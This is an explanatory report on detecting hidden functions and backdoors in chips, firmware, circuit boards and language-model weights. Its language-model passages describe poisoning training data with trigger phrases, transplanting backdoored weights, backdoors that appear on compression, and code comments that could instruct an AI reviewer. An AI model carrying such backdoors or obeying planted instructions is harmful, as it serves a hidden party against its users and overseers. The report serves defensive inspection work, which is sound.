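# Verifying hidden functionality in hardware, firmware and trained model weights

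## What a hidden function is and why ordinary testing misses it

A hidden function is behaviour in a product that its documentation does not disclose, whether or not anyone meant harm by it. Hidden functions can exist in chips, in firmware (the software stored in a device that runs its hardware) and in the weights of a neural network (the learned numbers that determine what the network does). Inspectors look for them on behalf of buyers who did not build the product and cannot simply take the seller's word, such as telephone companies, armed forces and firms that use someone else's language model on their own data. Hidden functions are hard to find mainly because a product can behave correctly through years of use and still contain one that nobody has triggered.

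### The terms

*CWE-912*, an entry in MITRE's public catalogue of software and hardware weaknesses, defines hidden functionality as functionality that is undocumented, absent from the specification and not accessible through any interface that users or administrators would find obvious. Examples include a game that programmers left in a product as a joke, an undisclosed remote-login service on a wireless access point whose manual says it can be configured only through a web page, and a line in a payment routine that e-mails every card number to the developer who added it. Even the game matters for security, because it gives an attacker more code to attack.

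Many hidden functions are undocumented maintenance features, which can expose a device to attack even though the designer intended no harm. Chip designers commonly leave in a few undocumented "chicken bits", which switch off features so that engineers can isolate a faulty component or test a part they could not otherwise control. MITRE's *CWE-1242* gives the example of a device that checks its firmware at every start but also contains special access commands for failure analysis, intended only for the designer. An attacker who extracts and studies the device's code can find these commands, send them over a serial port before the check finishes, and then read and write the device's memory.

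A backdoor is a hidden function that gives someone access or influence the owner did not agree to. Zdziarski (2016), in *Backdoor*, proposed a three-part test of intent, consent and access. Thomas and Francillon, in *Backdoors*, divide the mechanism into an input source, a trigger, a payload, and the privileged state the payload leads to. In one of their examples, a program compares the user name with a fixed word and, if they match, gives that user administrator's rights and opens a command line. This model fits routers better than neural networks. A neural network that writes insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears in a request gives nobody access, but someone other than its owner is influencing what it writes, so the definition includes influence as well as access.

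The trigger is the input or condition that activates a hidden function, in that example the fixed user name. It need not come from a user, since a program can read the system clock and act only between two dates. Researchers first used single odd words as triggers in language models, and have since used long text templates, topics, cues that carry over between languages, and numerical vectors. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats a trigger as a class of conditional patterns instead of a single string. It separately describes unwanted behaviour that has no trigger, where a model may generally refuse fewer harmful requests, or more harmless ones, after further training.

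If a login routine mistakenly copies the user name into an 80-character space without checking its length, it has a bug. A longer name spills into neighbouring memory, and a careful attacker can use the spill to take over the program. But somebody may have left the check out on purpose. Thomas and Francillon distinguish the two cases by comparing the system the developer had in mind, the system that exists and the system the user expects. A backdoor is present in the first two but not the third, while an accidental flaw is present only in the system that exists. A backdoor in the form of a bug, which Thomas and Francillon call a deniable backdoor, can't be distinguished from an accidental bug on technical evidence alone, because an inspector can examine the product but not the developer's mind.

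### Where something can enter

To make a digital chip, engineers at a design house first write code in a specialised language that describes what the circuit should do, and fill in parts of the design with ready-made ones bought from other firms. Software translates the code into a network of standard cells, which are small stock blocks such as inverters. Other software arranges the cells and wires into the layout, a digital file that fixes the position of every transistor and wire. The design house sends the layout to a foundry, a contract factory that uses it to make masks, the stencils for printing the circuit on silicon, and then prints the chips. Testing and packaging follow.

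A hardware Trojan, meaning a malicious change to the circuit, can enter at nearly all of these steps. An employee of the design house or the supplier of a bought-in design can write it into the description. A corrupted design tool can insert it during translation. The supplier of the standard cells could also insert it. Saravanan, Paria and colleagues (2026) automated such an attack in *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans*. The attack searches a design for cells whose inputs rarely take a certain combination, then corrupts the output of a chosen cell only when that combination occurs.

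Once the layout leaves the design house, anyone who intercepts the file can alter it. A single foundry employee with access to the file can too, for example by swapping one standard cell for another from the same library. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) points out that this employee needs no accomplices, because the normal production line carries the swap through like any other part of the layout. If the whole foundry is malicious, it can make almost any change, even to the chemical treatment of individual transistors. *Hardware Trojans in Chips* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2020) lists the specification and the chip's entry to the market among the trustworthy stages, and classes about half of the production process as untrusted. It rates testing as only semi-trusted, since a dishonest tester can falsify the results.

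Firmware has a shorter chain. Programmers write source code, which other people can read. A compiler and other build tools turn the source into the binary, the machine code that the device runs. The maker loads the binary at the factory and later sends out updates. A programmer can put a hidden function into the source, and so can the supplier of a component that the maker includes without reading it closely. Thomas and Francillon note that manufacturers have unknowingly shipped backdoors this way. Whoever controls the compiler or the build server can add code to the binary that isn't in the source. Whoever controls the update server can send a different binary, and anyone who handles the device on its way to the buyer may be able to overwrite its memory.

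To build a language model, developers collect text, much of it from the public web, and pre-train a base model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). They then fine-tune the model on smaller sets of chosen examples and on human ratings of its answers, and either release the weights or sell access to the model. Other firms fine-tune released weights again for their own purposes. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, different organisations often carry out different steps, and attackers can exploit most of them.

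Outsiders can tamper with training data. Some training sets are lists of web addresses, so an attacker can buy domains on the list and change what they serve. A very small amount of text may be enough to plant a hidden function. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models of between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the individual weights) and planted documents in which a trigger phrase preceded gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size produced gibberish when given the phrase and otherwise wrote normally, but 100 documents did not reliably have this effect. For the largest model, the 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. Anthropic, the AI company that took part in the work, adds that nobody yet knows whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour, and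 that an attacker's main difficulty is getting chosen documents into the training set.

Later in the chain, workers who write examples or rate answers can plant a trigger, as can customers who upload data to a fine-tuning service. Anyone can download a clean model from a public hosting platform, alter it and upload it again. *BackFlush* (2026) describes how an attacker can add a backdoor this way with little compute, by training a small backdoored model and transplanting some of its weights into a large one. Firms also often compress models by storing weights at lower numerical precision to save memory, and attackers can exploit this. Vassilev and colleagues cite work in which the full-precision model appeared benign but the compressed version was harmful.

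Model files can also carry ordinary malware that runs when someone loads them. Microsoft, which published research on a scanner for backdoored models in February 2026, treats detecting such malware as a well-understood task for conventional malware scanners. A backdoor in the weights consists of numbers among the model's billions of others and involves no malicious code.

### Matching a reference, and trusting it

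Every inspection must establish whether the item matches a reference and whether the reference itself is free of unwanted functions. A reference (often called "golden" by engineers) is a trusted version of the item, such as a design file, source code or a known-good sample.

Checking that a chip matches its reference design cannot reveal a backdoor that is already in the reference. Suppose an engineer at the design house writes a backdoor into the circuit description. The layout then contains it, the foundry manufactures the layout faithfully, and an inspector who compares the silicon with the layout, transistor by transistor, finds no difference. Dorschel and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They assume that the design is benign when it leaves the design house, and exclude disloyal employees, subverted tools and malicious bought-in designs from their study. The attack that Saravanan and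 colleagues built exploits the same kind of assumption, because the corrupted cell library is part of the reference an inspector would use.

The same holds for software. Binary equivalence means that the binary in use was produced from the inspected source code, but someone still has to read that source. Model weights are usually matched with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the file changes. The publisher posts the hash and the buyer recomputes it. If the two match, nobody altered the file on the way, but the publisher's original file may still contain a backdoor.

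Inspectors can also compare earlier stages of the design, for example by checking the layout against the circuit description as well as the silicon against the layout. Each added check means trusting an earlier document instead, and at some point a person has to read one and judge it. This is laborious but feasible for source code. Weights differ most from the other products here. Vassilev and colleagues warn that organisations may be unable to audit a model's weights in the way they can often audit open-source software. The training data and training program are somewhat like source code, but nobody can tell from reading them what the finished model will do.

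Showing that source code has no hidden function is also not enough, because the router may run a binary built from other code. A failed match between the two doesn't necessarily mean tampering, because a different compiler version can also change a binary. Similarly, a speck of dirt can change a microscope image used to check a chip.

### Why trying inputs is not enough

Testing a chip without a reference, by feeding it inputs and watching for anything odd, is unlikely to reveal a hidden function that responds to one particular 64-bit value. There are 2⁶⁴ such values, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, so trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 585 years. A tester who runs the machine for a full year has roughly one chance in 585 of hitting the trigger.

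The same machine could try every 32-bit trigger in about four seconds, so the protection depends entirely on the trigger's length. A thousand machines would reduce the 585 years to about seven months, but the attacker can lengthen the trigger to 128 bits, which multiplies the work by 1.8 × 10¹⁹ and requires only a somewhat larger comparison circuit. The attacker can also require several values in a fixed order, or a certain date. These estimates assume that the tester knows where to enter the trigger, which is rarely the case.

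In a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a four-token phrase allows about 6 × 10¹⁸ combinations, a third of the 64-bit figure, but each test means running the model, which takes far longer than a billionth of a second. However, Microsoft found that triggers in models are fuzzy. A fragment or a corrupted version of the phrase often sets off the behaviour, and in some models a single token from it is enough. An exact comparison in a circuit or a program responds only to the complete, correct value, so the 585 years are a fair estimate for chips and firmware but too pessimistic for many of the backdoors that researchers have planted in models.

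A tester who hits the trigger must also notice its effect. Dong and colleagues describe a Trojan that, once active, sends out the bits of a secret key as radio signals that an ordinary receiver can pick up. Someone who checks only the chip's normal outputs could miss it. A language model often has no single correct output to check against, and subtly insecure code can pass for an ordinary mistake.

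### Access and error

How much an inspector can do beyond ordinary testing depends on access. An inspector with black-box access can only submit inputs and see outputs, like a customer using a model hosted on a company's servers. White-box access also lets the inspector read the internals. Many real cases fall in between, such as when an inspector has a model's weights but not its training data.

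With white-box access, an inspector can find a hidden function without guessing its trigger. MITRE suggests running live tests on a program, recording which parts of the code they never reach, and then reading those parts closely. A 64-bit comparison that would take centuries to satisfy by guessing is only a few lines of code in a listing. Detailed inspection of silicon usually destroys the chip, so an inspector can examine only a sample and must infer the rest. The approach largely fails for model weights, because almost every weight in a standard dense network contributes to almost every output, and testing therefore leaves no unused part to inspect. Vassilev and colleagues also mention constructions of backdoors that are undetectable even in theory.

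Any method can produce false positives, where it flags a clean item, and false negatives, where it passes an altered one. Stricter settings usually reduce false negatives but increase false positives, and because real alterations are rare, the false positives can far outnumber them. Suppose someone has swapped one of a chip's million cells, and an image comparison wrongly flags one clean cell in a thousand. The inspector has to examine about a thousand false alarms by hand to find, at best, one swapped cell. Loosening the threshold enough to make the alarms manageable may let the swapped cell through.

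## Checking a chip: the design files and the finished silicon

A chip's designers can check the design files for hidden functions before the chip is manufactured, and so can a customer with enough bargaining power to obtain the files. Hidden functions are easiest to remove at this stage because the circuit is still text that can be edited, whereas nobody can patch the circuit once the foundry has made the chip. The finished chip still needs its own check, because someone could change the design after it leaves the design house.

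### Reading and proving the design

Reviewers read a circuit description much as they would read a program. Engineers call this code RTL, for register-transfer level, because it specifies how values move between registers (small stores of bits) at each clock tick. To find a backdoor, reviewers look for logic that the specification doesn't explain, such as a comparison between an input and a long constant, a counter that no other part needs, or a path from a secret key to an output pin.

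Security chips are harder to check because they contain code that looks odd for good reasons. *Mjolnir* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the start-up firmware of OpenTitan, an open-source security chip. The firmware stores true and false as 0x739 and 0x1d4 instead of 1 and 0, and it rechecks some values immediately after checking them. Both measures protect against an attacker who disturbs the chip to flip a single bit. A reviewer who didn't know this could report the code as redundant or overlook a place where the protection was missing.

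Formal proof covers every possible input. An engineer states a property that the circuit must have, for example that a program without administrator's rights can never change the register holding its privilege level. Software called a model checker treats the circuit as a set of states with rules for moving between them, and searches for a sequence of inputs that makes the property fail. If it finds one, it prints the sequence, which shows the inspector the trigger. If it establishes that none exists, the property holds even for 64-bit values that nobody would guess. A related technique tracks the flow of information, and can prove that the bits of a key never influence a given output.

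A formal proof covers only the properties that someone specified. According to *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* (2025), formal methods are strong when the specification is precise and complete, but give little coverage of Trojans that fall outside it. For example, a proof about the privilege register does not rule out a circuit that leaks a key through the power supply. Formal methods are also hard to apply to large circuits, because each flip-flop, a one-bit memory, doubles the number of states a circuit could be in. A block with 1,000 flip-flops has up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states. Model checkers can avoid most of the work of searching these states, but engineers usually apply them to selected blocks rather than a whole chip.

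Equivalence checking compares two versions of the same design. Engineers commonly run it after software has translated the RTL into a netlist, which lists the standard cells and the connections between them. The checker pairs up the flip-flops in the two versions. For each pair, it connects the logic feeding the two flip-flops to an XOR gate, which outputs 1 only when its inputs differ. A solver looks for an input that makes any of these gates output 1. If none exists, the two versions compute the same thing. This check can expose a trigger that a corrupted design tool added, without anyone having to guess the trigger's value. Similar software extracts the circuit from the finished layout and compares it with the netlist.

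These checks compare against a reference, so they miss a backdoor that was in the RTL from the start. A corrupted cell library like the one Saravanan and colleagues built can also defeat them.

### Circuitry that almost never does anything

A backdoor in the RTL must show no effect during testing, and an inspector can use this to find it. The simplest approach, as with software, is to read closely any code the tests never ran, but researchers have designed Trojans that escape this check.

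FANCI (Functional Analysis for Nearly-Unused Circuit Identification), an early tool from Columbia University, doesn't depend on which tests somebody ran. It estimates how much influence each wire has on the wires it feeds. For a wire w₁ that feeds a wire w₂, imagine a table that lists the value of w₂ for every combination of inputs. Then:

control value of w₁ over w₂ = (rows in which flipping w₁ changes w₂) ÷ (all rows)

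In an AND gate with two inputs, flipping one input changes the output only when the other is 1, so the control value is 1/2. A backdoor triggered by a particular 66-bit code needs something like an AND gate with 66 inputs. Flipping one of those inputs changes the output only when the other 65 are all 1, so the control value is 1/2⁶⁵. The full truth table would be far too large to write out, so FANCI samples its rows and flags wires with unusually low control values.

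FANCI also measures how heavily a wire's output favors 0 or 1. This helps it catch a "time bomb" that counts clock ticks and acts after 2⁴⁰ of them. A chip running at a billion ticks a second gets there in about 18 minutes, but simulators are so much slower that a test would rarely reach that count. The wire that sets off the bomb has the value 1 in only one of 2⁴⁰ cases, so FANCI flags it.

*A Red Team/Blue Team Assessment of Functional Analysis Methods* (Waksman, Rajendran and colleagues, 2014) describes a contest in which research groups from several continents tried to defeat FANCI. Each group hid one backdoor in each circuit it submitted and could design the circuit itself, so the defenders had often never seen a clean version. The defenders had about three days and spent roughly an hour per design interpreting the results. They caught every stealthy backdoor but missed several that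 were active much of the time, including one that the ordinary reset signal switched on and another that worked only on the falling edge of the clock. FANCI ignores such circuits by design, and Waksman and colleagues recommend combining it with ordinary testing, which should detect backdoors that are active so often.

Some contestants did better by placing flip-flops between almost every pair of gates in critical parts of the circuit. The tool mostly stopped its analysis at a flip-flop, so it examined the trigger in small pieces that looked less unusual. In one of these designs, the defenders could tell at a glance that something was wrong but had trouble working out what the backdoor did.

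The contest allowed only digital backdoors, so it gives no evidence about analog ones or about triggers such as temperature. Inspectors also have to sort through false positives, since circuits without backdoors contain rarely used parts too, such as those that handle errors. An attacker who knows how these tools work can design a backdoor that evades them, as Zhang, Yuan and Xu showed in *DeTrust* (2014).

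### What language models add

Language models can now do a useful share of the reading. In MacDonald and colleagues' system, one agent (a language model that can run tools) summarises the project, including its deliberate oddities. Other agents read one file each and suggest possible flaws. Another agent tries to refute these suggestions, and a further agent writes a test for each one that survives, to demonstrate the flaw in unmodified code. The system reported five previously unknown flaws in 23,500 lines of OpenTitan's RTL for $146, and the project's maintainers confirmed all five.

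How much the system misses is easier to measure on code whose flaws have since become known. In the firmware of Caliptra, an open-source security block for data-centre chips, the system found 10 of 34 known flaws when it used Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, and 17 when it used Gemini 4 Argon. With Flash, the file readers had found 18, but the reviewing agent wrongly dismissed eight. Five scans of the same code with Flash found 25 distinct issues, 16 of which appeared in only one scan. A single scan that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that the code has no flaws.

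All of these were honest mistakes, and planted backdoors may be harder to find. MacDonald and colleagues assume that the code does not try to manipulate the reviewer, for example through comments containing instructions to the language model, but a malicious supplier has no reason to avoid this. The supplier could also run the same system privately and keep rewriting the backdoor until the system no longer flagged it.

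In *TrojanLoC*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025) had the language model GPT-4.1 add Trojans to about 4,000 small designs, producing more than 16,000 altered versions for training a detector. A second language model, specialised in circuit code, converted each design into a list of numbers, and a conventional classifier learned to separate altered designs from clean ones. The detector reached an F1 score of 0.99, where 1 would mean that it found every Trojan and raised no false alarms. It could also rank individual lines of code by suspicion, consistently placing the Trojan's lines in the top 3–5%.

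These figures would be worse on a real chip. About 80% of the designs contained a Trojan, and the published scores imply that the classifier wrongly flagged roughly 4% of the clean ones. On a chip with 1,000 modules, only one of them altered, that rate would produce about 40 false alarms. The test was also limited because GPT-4.1 wrote all the Trojans. Xiao and colleagues removed telltale comments and variable names, but the classifier may still have learned GPT-4.1's habits instead of what Trojans have in common.

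Older methods can still outperform machine learning when the types of Trojan are known. In a 2025 contest organised by Cadence, which makes chip-design software, entrants had to find ten known types of Trojan in netlists, where translation had already mixed the Trojan's gates with the rest of the design. Nader Tehrani, Davoodi and Topaloglu (2026), in *Demystifying Gate-Level Localization of RTL Trojans*, wrote search rules by hand. One Trojan resets the chip when two particular values arrive in succession, so its rule looks for a row of flip-flops that stores the previous input and feeds a single control signal through a comparison. The rules averaged 2.957 points out of 3 on designs that contained a Trojan, and processed all 60 test designs in under a minute. They beat a detector built on BERT, an early language model, and trained on the contest's examples. But writing the rules required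 knowing the ten patterns, and the rules offer little protection against other types of Trojan.

Engineers increasingly use language models to write RTL, which also gives attackers a new way to insert Trojans. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026) addresses backdoored models that write a Trojan into the circuit when the engineer's request contains a trigger. Its defence works while the model is generating code. For the chip's eventual buyer, the result is the same as if a dishonest engineer had written the Trojan.

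### Photographing the silicon

A company that buys a standard processor off the shelf usually cannot run these checks. *COVERT* (2026) points out that existing methods assume a Trojan-free reference, access to the internal design or permission to modify it. It adds that such a buyer sees little of how the chip was made. Microscope inspection can reveal what the foundry actually built, but it also needs a reference, either the layout or a chip already known to be good.

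In a chip, layers of metal wiring sit above the transistors that make up the standard cells. To recover the whole circuit, an inspector has to polish or etch the layers away one at a time and photograph each. Asadi estimates in *Trojan Scanner* that this full reverse engineering takes months and 50 to 100 samples. Checking only the cells takes hours and one sample, because the inspector can reach them from the back of the chip.

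To compare a finished chip with its layout, a technician mills away most of the silicon on the chip's underside and etches off the rest with a chemical that exposes the cells. A scanning electron microscope then sweeps a beam across the surface and records an image point by point. Each image covers only a small tile, so software stitches thousands of them together. The software flips the combined image, because a view from the back is mirrored, and stretches it slightly to correct stitching errors until it lines up with the layout. It then crops the image of each cell and compares it with the layout at that position.

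Imaging time depends on how much detail the inspector needs. Asadi gives figures for a chip 1.5 millimetres square, made in a 130-nanometre process (a generation of manufacturing technology; smaller numbers mean finer circuits). The microscope can capture the entire chip in one second, but each pixel then covers about 3 micrometres, which is far too coarse to show the inside of a cell. With 225 tiles and pixels of about 49 nanometres, imaging takes about 52 minutes. With 5,625 tiles, pixels of about 10 nanometres and the slowest scan, which gives the least noise, it takes almost 31 days.

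Large chips take much longer to image. In the study described next, imaging roughly one square millimetre of a 28-nanometre chip took about 36 hours. At that rate, a processor of 600 square millimetres would take one microscope about two and a half years.

Because the inspection destroys the chip, the buyer also has to assume that the uninspected chips match it. They probably do if they came from the same masks, but a dishonest foundry could use altered masks for part of an order, so the conclusion is stronger if the inspector samples more chips.

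### A trial on four real chips

In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested this method on four manufactured chips, made in 90-, 65-, 40- and 28-nanometre processes. A red team made ten changes per chip at random positions, and a blue team tried to find them without knowing what or where they were. The red team could not alter finished silicon, so it altered the layout files instead (Tupe, 2023, *German Researchers Devise New Method to Detect Manipulations in Chips*). This does not affect the comparison, because the silicon and the file differ either way.

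On each chip, four of the changes simulated an added cell. The red team edited the layout file to show filler cells, which only occupy gaps, where the chip had logic. Logic cells contain vias, small vertical metal connections that appear as bright dots when seen from the back of the chip. Filler cells have none, so the blue team's software searched for dots where the layout showed filler. The other six changes simulated swapping one logic cell for another. To find these, the software took one cell of each type as a template and looked for cells with the same label that didn't match it.

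The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes. It found all 16 added cells and all 18 swaps on the three older chips, but only three of the six swaps at 28 nanometres. It also raised 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells, or about one in 6,600. A person can look through 517 images, so the method was practical on chips of this size. Debris or dust caused 161 of the false alarms. Tupe notes that a speck or a hair can also cover a whole row of cells, leaving the inspector with no evidence about any of them.

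The images of the 28-nanometre chip were noisier, which may explain the misses, and a better microscope might have helped. The cells may instead have looked too much alike, in which case it would not have. Choosing the changes at random also weakened the test, because a real attacker would pick the swaps that are hardest to see.

### Cells that look the same

Dorschel and colleagues reanalysed the same images in 2026 to separate these explanations. They reduced each cell to the positions of its vias. For every type of cell, they lined up up to 50 examples and kept only the vias found in most of them, which removed dirt and imaging noise. They then scored pairs of cell types by the share of vias that coincide. If two cells have 16 vias between them and 12 line up, the score is 0.75. A score of 1 means the patterns are identical. They compared only cells of equal width and different logic,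 since an attacker can swap these without disturbing the layout.

They also changed the test for a swap. The 2023 software flagged a cell if it fitted its label badly, so a noisy image could cause a false alarm. The new method flags a cell only if another type fits it clearly better. A stray bright dot tends to lower the fit to every type equally, so it is less likely to cause a false alarm. The table shows the results for the swapped cells.

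| Process | Cells on the chip | Swaps found, 2023 | False alarms, 2023 | Swaps found, 2026 | False alarms, 2026 | Pairs with identical via patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 | 1 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | over 5,000 | 0 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 | 1 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 | 5 |

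The new method detected every swap, including the three missed in 2023, so better analysis solved part of the problem. But it raised many false alarms at 65 nanometres, where bright blemishes in the images resembled vias. Dorschel and colleagues suggest running both methods, because the older one worked well on those images.

The identical pairs in the last column are more worrying, because an attacker could swap one cell for the other and reverse a signal without visibly changing the chip. At 28 nanometres, four of the five pairs consist of an inverter, which turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1, and a buffer, which passes its input on unchanged. The fifth is an XOR gate and its inverse, XNOR, and the pair at 90 nanometres is of the same kind. At 40 nanometres, the two cells supply a constant 1 and a constant 0. No pair at 65 nanometres is identical, but the closest two score 0.97, and the method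 would still miss about half of all swaps for two of the ten most similar pairs.

The finding doesn't contradict the perfect detection score, because the red team's random swaps hadn't used the identical pairs. To see what an attacker could do with such cells, Dorschel and colleagues designed, but never manufactured, two versions of Ibex, a small open-source processor. Two swaps in the 28-nanometre version, or three in the 65-nanometre one, were enough to make the processor treat every program as fully privileged. This backdoor is always on, so anyone who tested whether an ordinary program could reach protected memory would notice it. Hiding it behind a trigger would take considerably more swaps.

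A sharper microscope would not fix this, because the cells themselves are more alike at 28 nanometres. Even after the averaging had removed most of the noise, pairs of cells at that size had a mean similarity score of 0.5, against 0.35 to 0.37 at the older processes. Dorschel and colleagues expect the similarity to increase in newer processes, but they are extrapolating from four cell libraries, only one of them at 28 nanometres, and the most advanced chips today are several generations beyond that.

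Their remedy is to avoid the lookalikes when designing the chip. The design must contain neither member of an identical-looking pair, because an attacker could swap either one for the other. An attacker can still take a lookalike cell from the foundry's library, but it will look different from the cell it replaces. In the 28-nanometre library, this meant forbidding nine types of cell. Design software found other ways to build the same functions, which made the Ibex processor 0.013% larger, increased its power use by 0.022% and worsened its timing by 0.047%. These effects are so small that there is little reason not to do this for any chip that somebody intends to inspect. It does not help buyers of existing chips, however.

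Even with this precaution, an image taken from the back shows the cells but not the wiring above them. Asadi lists Trojans that only thin a power or clock line in the lowest metal layer, so that the chip wears out early or fails. Finding these requires exposing or imaging that layer too.

### Electrical fingerprints

Electrical tests leave the chip intact, so a buyer can apply them to every unit. Added circuitry draws some power even while it waits for its trigger, and a wire with extra circuitry attached carries signals slightly more slowly. An inspector runs the same inputs through known-good chips and suspect ones, records power use, signal delays or radio emissions, and looks for a difference. To obtain known-good chips, the inspector can measure several and then take them apart under a microscope to confirm that they match the layout.

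No two chips are the same, even when neither contains a Trojan. Small differences in layer thickness or transistor width change how much power each chip uses and how fast it runs. As Trippel, Shin and colleagues note in *T-TER* (2019), the comparison can reveal a Trojan only if its effect is larger than this variation.

Suppose that clean chips draw 100 milliwatts on average, with a standard deviation of 2 milliwatts between chips. A Trojan that made up a tenth of the circuit might add 10 milliwatts, which would be obvious. Two extra cells in a circuit of a million would add about 0.2 microwatts, one ten-thousandth of the standard deviation. Measuring the same chip repeatedly removes instrument noise but not the variation between chips.

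Averaging over many chips doesn't solve the problem either. The uncertainty in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of chips, so detecting an effect of one ten-thousandth of the standard deviation takes roughly 10,000², or 100 million, chips. Inspectors do better by exercising one small block at a time. If only 1,000 cells are active, the same two cells add 0.2% to the power, but that is still only a tenth of a 2% variation.

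Some researchers group chips by their power measurements and look for outliers, so they don't need a known-good sample. *COVERT* notes that the inspector still needs to know the design to choose useful inputs. Grouping also fails if every chip in the batch contains the same Trojan, as would happen if someone changed the masks. Electrical tests are also poorly suited to finding the lookalike swaps, because the swaps add no cells. Dorschel and colleagues expect that detecting them through power or timing would be very difficult, but did not measure this.

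### Dopant-level and analog Trojans

Foundries add traces of other elements to silicon, a process called doping, to give each region its electrical properties. A dopant-level Trojan changes the doping of existing transistors so that they behave differently. It adds no cells and moves no wires, so the altered chip still matches its layout in an ordinary microscope image. The change is also too small to stand out in a power measurement. Checks on the design files can't detect it because it exists only in the silicon.

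A functional test could still catch the circuit giving wrong answers, but attackers can plan for this too. Many chips contain a self-test that feeds a fixed series of inputs through the circuit and condenses the outputs into a short signature. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) describes Trojans chosen so that the altered circuit produces the same signature as a clean one. Extra circuits can be built into the chip to detect Trojans, but the foundry that inserts the Trojan can alter those as well.

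Researchers disagree about how well microscopy can detect changes in doping. Trippel and colleagues describe dopant-level Trojans as detectable by optical microscopy and hard for the attacker to control. According to the 2015 paper on self-tests, advanced imaging can reveal them in theory, but this is extremely difficult in practice for large, modern designs. Dorschel and colleagues take a middle position, that electron microscopy can make differences in doping visible but getting images of even quality across a whole chip would be expensive. These views are mostly compatible, because an inspector who already suspects a particular group of transistors can probably check them, but nobody has a cheap way to check a million.

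Analog Trojans are nearly the reverse case. The best-known one, A2, consists of one capacitor and one logic gate. Trippel and colleagues explain that it lets an ordinary program gain a processor's highest privileges. Digital design tools have no natural way to represent its trigger, because they treat every signal as 0 or 1 and the charge in a capacitor changes gradually. Functional tests are unlikely to set it off, and two cells are far too few for electrical fingerprinting to detect. But the capacitor and gate take up space where the layout shows neither, and an electron microscope can pick them up. Asadi includes an added capacitor of this kind among the insertions visible in microscope images.

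Detecting such small additions after manufacture is so uncertain that Trippel and colleagues try to prevent them. An added Trojan has to connect to an important wire, such as the one carrying the privilege level. Their software surrounds these wires with guard wires, so an attacker cannot reach them without cutting or moving a guard wire. An inspector can later check a guard wire by sending a pulse down it and timing the echo, which changes if anyone has shortened or bent the wire. The protection adds about 1% overhead.

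Guard wires work only against additions. In 2019, Trippel and colleagues knew of no documented stealthy, controllable Trojan that worked by replacing existing parts, and they excluded such attacks. The cell swaps of 2026 use the wires already in place, so guard wires would not stop them. A designer worried about both attacks would need both guard wires and the restricted list of cells.

### Imaging without destroying the chip

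An inspector who could photograph the inside of a chip without damaging it could check every unit and still use it afterward. Two techniques nearly make this possible, and Dorschel and colleagues identify the main obstacle to each.

X-ray tomography combines views from many angles into a three-dimensional picture, including the metal wiring that a photograph of the cells leaves out. So far it can resolve nanometre-scale detail only with the beam from a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator. Few buyers can book synchrotron time for a sample, let alone every chip in a shipment. X-rays are also poorly suited to finding dopant-level Trojans, because doping replaces so few atoms that it hardly changes how the silicon absorbs or bends the beam.

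Infrared imaging needs much simpler equipment. Silicon is transparent to infrared light with a wavelength above about 1.1 micrometres, so a camera can look through the back of a chip at the circuit inside. However, an ordinary microscope cannot separate features much closer together than half the wavelength, here about 0.55 micrometres. On the 28-nanometre chip that Puschner and colleagues photographed, the average cell covers about 0.66 square micrometres, the area of a square 0.8 micrometres on a side. A whole cell appears as little more than a blurred spot, and the vias inside it are invisible. Lenses pressed against the silicon improve the resolution about threefold, which is still not enough to count vias. At this resolution an inspector can check that the large blocks of a chip are in the right places and that nobody has added another, but cannot tell one cell from the next.

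## Checking circuit boards and shipments

Most buyers receive chips already soldered to a circuit board, together with memory, capacitors, connectors and sometimes a radio. Someone who cannot alter a chip's layout may still be able to add or replace a chip on the board, even after the product has left the factory. Boards are easier to inspect than silicon because most of their parts are large enough to see without an electron microscope. But *SenTrojan* (2026) notes that researchers have studied board security less than chip security, and that visual inspection can miss some changes to analog circuits.

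### Comparing a board with its parts list and a known-good board

The parts list gives every component's part number and position. An inspector photographs both sides of the board at high resolution, reads the markings and looks for parts that are missing from the list or differ from it. Many differences are innocent, because makers substitute parts when a supplier runs out and the documents may be incomplete. After inspecting Chinese-made solar inverters, the US Department of Energy noted that "as built" documents often reflect only the communications features that are switched on, according to pv magazine's *U.S. authorities find no definitive evidence of hidden devices* (2026).

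With a known-good board, the inspector can also use software to align photographs of the two boards and highlight the differences, including an extra wire that wouldn't appear on a parts list. *The Big Hack Explained* (Mehta, Lu and colleagues, 2020) reviews imaging and automated inspection as ways to find implants. AI models that interpret images may take over some of this work, but *UniPCB* (2026), a benchmark for such models, tests them on manufacturing quality. A neatly soldered implant is not a manufacturing defect, so a good score is little evidence that a model can find one.

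Photographs also fail to reveal an implant that looks like the part it replaces. The hardware engineer Bunnie Huang argued in a 2019 talk that an implant can be indistinguishable from a normal component, according to Boing Boing's *Bunnie Huang's tour-de-force explanation* (2019).

X-rays reveal what is inside a component's housing, underneath a large chip and in the copper layers within the board, and *A survey of Digital Manufacturing Hardware and Software Trojans* (2023) recommends them for this. Wires on a board are typically around a tenth of a millimetre wide, so an ordinary laboratory machine is good enough. A single flat image superimposes all the layers, which makes a board with a dozen of them hard to read, but the inspector can separate them by combining views from several angles. An X-ray can expose a chip hidden inside what should be a plain capacitor, but it can't distinguish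 a genuine processor from one of the same size with an altered circuit.

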